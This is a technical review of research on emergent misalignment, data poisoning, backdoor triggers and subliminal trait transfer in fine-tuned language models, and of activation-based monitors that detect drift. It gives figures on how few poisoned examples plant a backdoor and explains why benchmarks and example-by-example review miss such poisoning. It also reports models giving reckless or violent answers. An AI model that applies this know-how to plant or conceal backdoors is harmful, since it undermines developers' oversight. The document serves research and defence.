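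For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, that captured most of this difference. The subspaces these directions span had an average overlap of 0.513 between subjects, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.0008. The overlap was even higher for writing style (0.801), but the persona directions that the subjects shared lay mostly outside those for style.

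Nadaf then removed the persona subspace in some experiments and added it in others. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, removing it from an activation $h$ gives

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged.

| Experiment | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% | |
| Subspace removed from activations throughout training | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
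| Subspace added to the original chat model | up to 45.4% | 0% with a random direction added |
| Subspace removed from weight gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |

As Nadaf increased the dose, the rate rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent.

Blocking weight updates along certain directions doesn't stop activations from moving along them, because later layers can turn a change elsewhere into a change along those directions. This could explain why removing the directions from the gradients had no effect. The two removal experiments also trained different sets of weight matrices, so they aren't a clean comparison.

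The fall to 0.0% is weak evidence because the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, and its score for following that data fell from 0.902 to 0. A model that hasn't learned the harmful lesson can't apply it to other subjects. The experiment may therefore show only that a model can't learn to be a reckless adviser without representing one, a possibility Nadaf acknowledges. Adding the subspace to the original model avoids this problem, but it shows only that these directions can cause misalignment, not that fine-tuning has to use them. When Nadaf removed the directions from an already misaligned model as it answered, misalignment fell by only 36%.

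In Nadaf's interpretation, the model treats bad advice as evidence about who wrote it. This would explain why Betley and colleagues saw no general misalignment when users asked for insecure code for a class, since a helpful author might write it too. To test this, Nadaf calculated how far a single training step would shift probability from aligned answers to misaligned ones. A step on insecure code shifted it more than a step on the same code with a classroom explanation, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared, so in this model the apparent intention barely affected the first step. A step on harmless chat pointed more strongly toward misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on the classroom version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on plain insecure code, which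 is, if anything, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found.

If the model is judging an author, bad advice on several subjects should also be stronger evidence about that author than the same amount on one. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects and found that training on it raised the probability of misaligned answers more than merging four separately trained models did. But the difference reversed when Nadaf also counted the change in the probability of aligned answers. The share of misaligned answers was 26.9% with four subjects and averaged 15.4% with one, but this difference was not statistically significant. These results are fairly weak evidence that the model infers an author.

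### The general lesson is easier

Which lesson a model learns could also depend on how large a change each one requires. Suppose a model's recklessness on a question is $3a+bm$, where $m$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The weight $a$ counts three times as much as $b$ because it acts on a general tendency that the model already has. Both weights start at zero, all the training data is medical, and fitting it requires a recklessness of 2.

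Gradient descent moves $a$ three times as fast as $b$ and stops at $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$. Medical questions now get the required 2, and every other question gets 1.8, even though the data contained only medical questions. Learning only the narrow lesson would require $b$ to reach 2 while $a$ stayed at zero, a change more than three times as large. But if the data also contained careful answers on other subjects, only the narrow lesson would fit.

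Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in real models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They got a model to learn only the narrow lesson by penalising KL divergence from the original model on other subjects. The general solution produced by ordinary fine-tuning was more efficient, meaning that it achieved a low training loss with a smaller change to the model, and more stable, meaning that its loss rose less when the solution was slightly disturbed. According to Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, the general solution also reached a lower loss and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

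If models could easily learn the narrow lesson without a penalty, some training runs should do so by chance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* searched for such runs by varying the learning schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. The largest alignment advantage of any run over another that had learned the data no better was 16 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but only 1.5 points on 320 questions, so the 16-point difference was probably noise. This fits the idea that the narrow lesson is hard to find, but all the runs used the same data and LoRA, and varying the schedule may not have led to many different solutions.

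Dubiński and colleagues' results with poisonous fish recipes are also consistent with this explanation. The general lesson fit the normal recipes in the mixture poorly, so the models learned a narrower one, which showed only in their answers to questions about fishing or the sea. That lesson was still broader than the data, because the bad answers about fishing trips had nothing to do with recipes.

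Nadaf looked for a direction with no curvature, along which a model could move toward misalignment without increasing its loss, as an extreme version of the explanation would predict, but didn't find one. The weight directions that the misaligned models shared had about seven times the curvature of random ones. A short move along a high-curvature direction changes behaviour a lot, so high curvature may be part of what makes the general lesson efficient. But Nadaf found these directions by looking at where fine-tuning had already moved the weights, which may have favoured directions with high curvature.

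### Erosion of earlier alignment

Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code brings back the pretrained model's behavior rather than adding a new character. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test measured the probability each version gave to an answer in which the model wishes it could kill people who threaten it. The probability was very low for the chat model, and much higher for the pretrained and fine-tuned models, which gave similar values.

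To look inside the models, Giordani defined an alignment direction at each layer $l$ as the difference between the average activations of the chat and pretrained models on insecure code:

$$v_l=\mu_l^{\text{chat}}-\mu_l^{\text{pretrained}}$$

In the early layers, the fine-tuned model was about as far along this direction as the chat model, but in later layers it moved back toward the pretrained model. Giordani also compared how chat training had changed the model's activations on insecure code and on toxic answers. One of the main directions of change for insecure code closely matched the main direction for toxic answers. Fine-tuning on code that damages this shared direction could therefore also affect how the model behaves outside coding.

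But this alignment direction includes everything that chat training changed, from good conduct to the format of answers. Giordani didn't test a model fine-tuned on secure code, which might move just as far back toward the pretrained model and still behave well.

Giordani's comparison of gradients is also hard to interpret. Giordani found that gradients from insecure code and from the same code with a classroom explanation were often unrelated or opposed, but only after subtracting an average. If that average covered both datasets, some opposition was guaranteed, because subtracting the common average of two equal-sized groups leaves the two group averages pointing in exactly opposite directions. Nadaf did not subtract an average and found that the first training steps on the two datasets had nearly the same effect on misaligned answers.

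Schreiber and Goldstein provide different evidence for erosion. The better aligned a model was before training on insecure code, the more its alignment fell (correlation -0.60), even after controlling for model size. Their p-value of 0.002 implies about 24 observations, presumably 12 open models with two training runs each. Counting each model once would give a p-value of about 0.04. A model that starts with a high score also has more room to fall, and Schreiber and Goldstein caution that well-aligned models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

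Some harmless data also causes misalignment, which is easier to explain by erosion than by a malicious character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, researchers trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum. The most upvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, though less so than the most downvoted ones. The OpenAI team likewise saw slight misalignment after only five to ten training steps on ordinary human-written text, but the models had also become slightly incoherent.

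Other results count against erosion as a full explanation. The OpenAI team repeated its bad-advice experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. That model had been trained as a helpful assistant, so it still had some good behavior to lose. But Evans reported that purely pretrained models, which had no alignment training to erode, also became misaligned.

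If fine-tuning exposed behavior the pretrained model already had, the fine-tuned and pretrained models should also do badly on the same questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compares their scores question by question and reports an average correlation of only about 0.3, meaning one model's scores explain roughly 9% of the variation in the other's. The pretrained models saw the questions in a different format, which may have lowered the correlation.

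### Predicting where it will spread

A model's activations before fine-tuning contain some information about which questions will later get misaligned answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* recorded the activations for each test question, measured their strength along 150 random directions, and fitted a formula to predict the alignment score of the answer after fine-tuning. The formula explained 22 to 52% of the variation in scores on questions not used to fit it. According to the paper's slides, its typical error was 3 to 7.5 points smaller than that of always guessing the average.

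They also found that fine-tuning moved the activations for training and test questions in similar directions. The movement was more similar for test questions whose original activations overlapped more with those for the training questions. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training questions explained only 26%. This resembles Kaplan and colleagues' finding that new facts disturb old ones that the model represents similarly. The pattern could arise without a malicious character, but it doesn't rule one out, because the overlap could predict how strongly a question brings out that character.

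Gradient similarity has been a worse predictor. Reddy and colleagues asked whether training on insecure code changes a model in the same direction as training on openly misaligned answers. They compared the gradient for each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples with the gradients for misaligned answers that the fine-tuned model had written. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance.

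| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, using the other model's misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

After fine-tuning, the link was strong in Mistral and modest in Qwen. Before fine-tuning, when a warning would be useful, it was close to chance in Qwen and below chance in Mistral. Qwen's gradients also ranked the examples mostly in reverse order when the misaligned answers came from Mistral. The models had already trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, which may partly explain the high scores after fine-tuning. Testing a model fine-tuned on secure code would help settle this.

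This near-null result is consistent with Nadaf's finding that insecure code barely differs from its classroom version in the first training step. Both results suggest that the gradients at the start of training are of little use for predicting whether a narrow dataset will cause general misalignment.

### Which explanations conflict

The pre-existing character and the easier solution are compatible explanations. If pretraining has already given a model a strong general tendency toward malice, a small change from fine-tuning can make it give bad advice. In the invented example, this character is why $a$ counts three times as much as $b$. The OpenAI team's features describe what the model learns, and Soligo and colleagues' measures help explain why it learns that instead of something narrower.

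The erosion and character explanations conflict only if each is taken as the full explanation. Alignment training may work by strengthening a helpful character, in which case weakening that character would let other characters emerge. If fine-tuning weakened the helpful character without erasing it, that would fit the quick recovery. Nadaf's persona directions overlap with the direction for the model's normal assistant character (0.565 on a scale where 1 means the same direction). But removing only the part that didn't overlap still cut misalignment to 0%, so the overlap doesn't fully explain that result.

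Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another. In their own results, the average score across the eight kinds of misconduct rose by 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. This difference is hard to explain if every model that learns from human writing acquires malicious characters, because Qwen3.8-27B should have them too. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the model's unusual architecture kept LoRA from modifying much of it, which they could check by training all the weights.

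If Nadaf's directions existed in a pretrained model and had the same effect there, that would be good evidence that the character comes from pretraining. If they appeared only after chat training, alignment training would be the more likely source. Erosion would be a less likely cause if models fine-tuned on secure code moved just as far back toward the pretrained model but stayed well behaved.

The most informative experiment would measure activations along the persona directions in a model like Soligo and colleagues' narrow one, which gives bad medical advice but behaves well otherwise. If the activations don't move, a model can learn the bad advice without the character, and the character would be a good explanation of the spread. If they move as far as in a generally misaligned model, something else must be keeping the bad advice confined to medicine.

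## Planted examples and traits no single example shows

Ouyang and Jin's results suggest that GPT-4o can tolerate some wrong answers in its fine-tuning data, but bad data is more dangerous if someone has planted it. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples to give a model a behaviour its developer doesn't want. The attacker often wants the behaviour to appear only after a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the prompt, and a model that responds to a trigger has a backdoor. The trigger version of the insecure-code experiment produced such a backdoor.

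### How many poisoned examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that placed a trigger before gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

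Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but to comply when the trigger followed them. Increasing the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

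By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (1.7%) and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.02%). Souly and colleagues say other formulas would fit about as well, but dataset size also had little effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A backdoor that made the model switch to German passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried.

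Ouyang and Jin's models tolerated hundreds of wrong answers, probably because the right answers covered the same kinds of question as the wrong ones and so offset their effect. When a trigger appears only in poisoned examples, no clean example does this.

The number can change with the learning rate. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues cut the rate to a sixteenth. Later training can also remove a backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came first, training Llama on up to 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but whoever wrote those examples had to know which behaviour to correct. Earlier research at Anthropic found that backdoors were more likely to survive such training in larger models.

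### Why test scores don't reveal a backdoor

A benchmark score averages over the benchmark's own questions, none of which contains the trigger. Training also teaches the model to behave normally without the trigger, since the poisoned datasets in the Llama experiment included a refusal for every harmful answer. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, refused every harmful test request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those that had it. The table shows its accuracy on three ordinary tests of 100 questions each.

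| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned, no poison | Fine-tuned, 100 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The poisoned model did better than the unpoisoned one on all three tests. Both did worse than the original, partly because fine-tuning on free-form answers had made them worse at replying with a single letter. A developer who saw the drop would have no reason to suspect poisoning. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, poisoned during pretraining, none of the scores on eight tests moved by more than one point.

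### Checking each token during training

Filters that judge whole examples can miss harmful training data. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, propose a defence that works token by token during fine-tuning. It compares two fixed models, one well aligned and one that the defender has deliberately made unsafe. The two give similar probabilities to harmless text, but the unsafe model gives much higher ones to harmful answers. If a training token has probability $p$ under the aligned model and $q$ under the unsafe one, then with the settings in their experiments the defence multiplies the token's usual training signal by about

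$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{2p}{p+q}\right)$$

A token with probability 0.3 under both models trains normally. One with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.49 gets 4% of the usual signal.

The next table gives attack success rates after ordinary SFT and after SFT with the defence. In the first two columns, the harmful supervision was inside otherwise harmless mathematics or dialogue-summary samples. In the third, all the data was openly harmful.

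| Model | Inside mathematics samples | Inside summary samples | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2% → 1.3% | 77.2% → 48.7% | 87.8% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% → 33.3% | 83.3% → 40.9% | 95.1% → 1.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91.5% → 42.0% | 90.0% → 75.4% | 91.5% → 3.9% |

The defence nearly eliminated the damage from openly harmful data but, except in one case, gave only partial protection against mixed samples. It did little harm to task performance, with scores between 4.1 points lower and 1.1 points higher than after ordinary SFT. In a backdoor version of the test, it cut attack success with the trigger from 71–91% to 20–49%. Without the trigger, attack success stayed below 2% for every model, with or without the defence. An and colleagues warn that the comparison may fail for kinds of harm that the unsafe model never learned.

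### Traits carried by number sequences

In those samples, the harmful text was at least present. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and published it in Nature in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
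2. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining responses.
4. They asked the student 50 questions about topics such as its favourite animal, 100 times each.

When the animal was the wolf and Qwen2.5-7B was both teacher and student, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best LoRA rank tested. The share was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512, and training all the weights eliminated the effect. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing text placed before a conversation. The 50.4% came from training and testing with Qwen's default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. When the test prompt identified it as ChatGPT instead, the share was 19.9%.

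Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can spread in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using misaligned teachers and harmless prompts. The misalignment reached the student even when the student wrote every response itself and the teacher only scored its tokens. It spread more strongly this way than through SFT on the teacher's responses, so although on-policy data protects old skills, it evidently doesn't protect against a misaligned teacher. With the same teacher, changing the prompts or responses affected how misaligned the student became, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most.

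### Why the starting model matters

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transfer depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. Let $d$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For some unrelated prompt, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that records how the outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$. The product of this step with the teacher's own change is

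$$d^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}Jd\right)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^{2}\ \ge\ 0$$

A small step therefore never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If $d$ was one gradient step toward the trait, then to a first approximation the student's step either strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged.

An invented example with two weights shows how a student without a shared start can move away from the trait. If $J$ is (2, 1) and $d$ is (0.1, −0.05), the outputs differ by 0.15. The student moves by $\eta$ times (0.30, 0.15), and the dot product of that move with $d$ is 0.0225$\eta$. A student that started elsewhere might have derivatives of (−1, 2). With the same output gap of 0.15, it would move by $\eta$ times (−0.15, 0.30). The dot product would then be −0.03$\eta$, and the negative sign means the student would move away from the trait.

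The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes thousands. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many steps and finds that part of the pull toward the teacher remains. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) measures this pull in a small network that classifies digits. The student's training gradient stayed weakly aligned with the trait's gradient throughout training, and this alignment contributed to the transfer.

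A shared base model helps but is not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models that shared only part of their history in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the median increase in that probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
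|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred between different models, though it was usually small. But when students learned from the teacher's full output probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage.

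### What the numbers carry

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector changes both what the model says about animals and which numbers it chooses, the latter in ways peculiar to that model. In learning to reproduce those choices, the student learns a similar vector and gets the love of cats with it. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. If this explanation is right, a preference that the vector can't produce shouldn't spread. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the vector directly never made Qwen prefer the animal, and none of those four preferences spread through numbers.

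*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that an earlier study traced most of the signal in the data to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced every number in the teacher's responses with one drawn at random in proportion to how often the teacher began a response with it, which preserved only those frequencies. In Pythia, 40 to 92% of the transfer survived, and in OLMo, 5 to 36%. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore in the frequencies of numbers across thousands of responses, which no single response could reveal.

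Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, and Blank and colleagues found that it needed both low-rank training and an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. But Tang, Anand and Paulo produced it in a small Pythia model while training all the weights with a fixed step size, so neither is necessary. Most of these experiments concern a favourite animal in models with at most 8 billion weights, so we can't assume that other traits spread as easily in larger models.

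### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

Meaningful examples that are individually harmless can also change how a model presents itself. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book by Audubon. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took on a broad 19th-century persona that went well beyond birds. The effect was much weaker in open models. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, 90 examples were enough to give a model a persona. When they added 3,000 ordinary responses, the persona appeared only when a trigger was present.

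An old name for a hawk isn't false or offensive, so a reviewer would have no reason to remove it. The reviewer would have to compare the examples to notice that all the names are out of date.

### The same examples in a different mixture

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can give examples an effect they don't have on their own. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as long as on the combined set had no effect.

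They explain this with a simple statistical model. In the original lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so the student can link German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in conversation is

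$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. The constants were chosen to illustrate the idea, so the close fit isn't evidence for it.

The same thing happened with old bird names and with examples of reward hacking. After training on 600 old names, Qwen3-8B showed the 19th-century persona to Michael 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 current bird names under other users' names raised this to 71.9%. In the reward-hacking test, the prompt attached to the bad examples drew misaligned answers 6.7% of the time after training on those examples alone, and 15.7% when they made up a fifth of a dataset of the same size. The untrained model's rate was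 4.3%.

These results qualify Souly and colleagues' conclusion that clean data makes little difference. In their Llama datasets, they always paired the poisoned examples with an equal number of refusals without the trigger, so they never tested the poison without those refusals.

A reviewer therefore can't show that a dataset is safe by reading its examples one by one. Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 lists contain nothing objectionable, and a model trained on them would also have passed testing. A reviewer can still reject openly harmful examples, which is worthwhile because Qi and colleagues needed only a few to remove a model's refusals.

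Methods that examine the whole dataset can find some traits that reading individual examples does not reveal. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that makes all the responses in a dataset most probable. On number sequences from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When they instead showed GPT-5.4-mini examples from the data and had it propose prompts over many rounds, it never named the right animal. Their method was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a vector added to its activations instead of an instruction. Recording which model wrote the data and how that model behaves would also help, because Askin and colleagues' results suggest that a misaligned teacher is a risk even when its prompts are harmless.

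## Tracking drift inside the model during training

Developers can't predict everything a dataset will do to a model by reading the data, and testing the finished model reveals damage only after they have paid for the training. They can also look inside the model at each checkpoint to see whether anything important has changed.

### What should stay in place

In this section, a model has kept its structural integrity if the internal quantities that its values and skills depend on are still close to where they were before fine-tuning. Researchers have mostly looked at trait directions, safety-related subspaces and the spectrum of the weights.

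If fine-tuning hasn't changed a trait such as honesty, the model's average activation on a fixed set of prompts should lie about as far along that trait's direction as before.

A safety-related subspace is a small set of directions that the model uses for something like refusing, and it should keep its orientation. Suppose the columns of $U_0$ and $U_t$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace before training and at step $t$. With $k$ directions, a common measure of overlap is

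$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_0^{\top}U_t\rVert_F^2$$

which adds up the squared entries of the matrix and divides by $k$. It is 1 if the subspace hasn't moved and 0 if the new one is at right angles to the old.

The spectrum of a weight matrix lists the strength of each of its directions. These directions come from the same decomposition that Abro and Tahir applied to weight changes.

All of these quantities also change during harmless fine-tuning, because a model has to change to learn anything. A useful monitor therefore has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, which is much harder than detecting change.

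### Signals already in the training log

Every training run records its loss, so a monitor based on the loss would need no extra measurements. But the loss covers only the dataset's responses, so a model learning reckless medical advice can have the same loss at every step as one learning careful advice. When Nghiem and colleagues trained a predictor to find misaligned checkpoints from the loss alone, it missed 47.0% of them and raised false alarms on 15.9% of the safe ones. A predictor based on the overall size of the LoRA weight change did no better, missing 50.2% and raising false alarms on 16.7%.

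A sudden change in the course of training might be more informative. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour in models trained with a rank-1 LoRA addition. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on careful advice, then on risky advice again. To see when training changed course, they compared the LoRA weights $v$ at each step with those five steps earlier and later:

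$$\cos\left(v_{t+5}-v_t,\ v_{t-5}-v_t\right)$$

This measure is -1 if training is moving in a straight line and +1 if training has doubled back. In the first phase, the measure jumped at about step 200, but the jump didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, it rose and fell many times, whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the gradients didn't show when misalignment began either.

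This is a negative result from one model and mainly one dataset. The misalignment scores that Rao and colleagues compare with the jump also seem to come from runs with a larger LoRA addition, though that may be a labelling slip. They did find one difference between the phases, with smaller gradients on careful advice than on risky advice. But their careful answers were originally much longer, and averaging over more tokens tends to shrink a gradient, so length could explain this. They had already misread the model's behaviour because of length, when it seemed to recover after only 40 careful examples and then to resist further bad advice. Once they made the answers equally long, they could misalign it again.

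### Seven traits and a danger line

Nghiem and colleagues got much better results from activations. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five instructions that embody it and five that contradict it, and paired every instruction with the same 30 questions. This gave 150 activations on each side, which they recorded in one layer at the last token before the model would begin its answer. If $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the two averages, the direction for trait $t$ is

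$$d_t=\frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\rVert}$$

They calculated the directions once, before any fine-tuning, and kept them fixed. Every ten training steps, they ran the current model on 115 neutral prompts, such as how to cope with a friend's betrayal or what music it likes, and averaged its activations. The drift along trait $t$ at checkpoint $k$ is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)}=\left(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t$$

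where $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average before training. The seven values together form the drift vector. The models' activations differed in size by a factor of about 80, so Nghiem and colleagues divided each drift vector by the length of $\bar h^{(0)}$.

A drift vector doesn't measure how badly a model will behave, so the researchers trained a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) for each model to estimate the misalignment rate from the vector's seven numbers. The training data came from 12 fine-tuning runs per model, on insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless set with a few answers to harmful requests. At each checkpoint, they measured the misalignment rate by asking the model 72 questions once each and having GPT-4o judge the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if its measured rate was above 6%, and the monitor raised an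 alarm if the predicted rate was.

With 72 usable answers, a checkpoint is labeled safe if four are misaligned (5.6%) and dangerous if five are (6.9%). A model whose true rate is 6% would typically score between about 3% and 9%, so some labels near the threshold are due to chance.

### What the monitor caught

In the main test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly harmful professional advice, and Betley and colleagues' number sequences with bad associations. They used three random seeds for each model and dataset, which produced 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones.

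| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona direction for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Distance along the main axis of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the whole activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona direction, or persona vector, is the difference between a model's average activations on evil responses and on helpful ones. It detected nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits did, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The choice of traits mattered, since seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints and seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9%.

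The main axis of drift is the direction in the seven-trait space along which runs vary most. It accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the calibration runs, and moving along it mostly meant becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. Tracking only the distance along this axis can miss large differences in misalignment. Two Llama runs both ended at about 0.49 along the axis but drifted differently on the individual traits. The one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on subtly harmful advice did so 29.2% of the time.

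Tracking one well-chosen trait can be enough. Tracking honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, while tracking harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed 29%, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues found that the most useful traits varied from model to model, which is a reason to track all seven.

Perhaps the most convincing test used matched data. Nghiem and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Turner and colleagues' dangerous sports dataset, had GPT-4o write a careful answer to each, and trained models on either the original reckless answers or the careful ones. The reckless answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4%, compared with at most 0.5% for the careful ones. The careful answers still moved Llama's activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate of only 3.4% for those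 runs, compared with 16.3% for the reckless ones. Across all four models, the monitor missed six of 96 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged two of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints, all close to the threshold for counting as dangerous.

In the main test, 24 runs became dangerous. The alarm came at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour in 16 of them, earlier in four and later in four, with an average lead of 0.4 training steps. Even an alarm that comes on time may be too late to save the run, since Elcock and colleagues found that SFT can cause substantial drift by the time a model has learned its task.

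The monitor takes less computation to run than the behavioural test. At each checkpoint it needs 115 readings and no generated text, whereas the test needs 72 written answers and 144 judgements by GPT-4o. But calibrating the monitor took 156 checkpoints per model, or more than 11,000 answers, so calibration makes sense mainly for a company that fine-tunes the same model many times.

### When the training changes

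The headline error rates are probably lower than a new user would get. The random forest was the most accurate of three predictors on the held-out data, but a user would have had little reason to choose it based on the calibration data. Gradient boosting, another tree-based predictor, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. A linear predictor missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1%.

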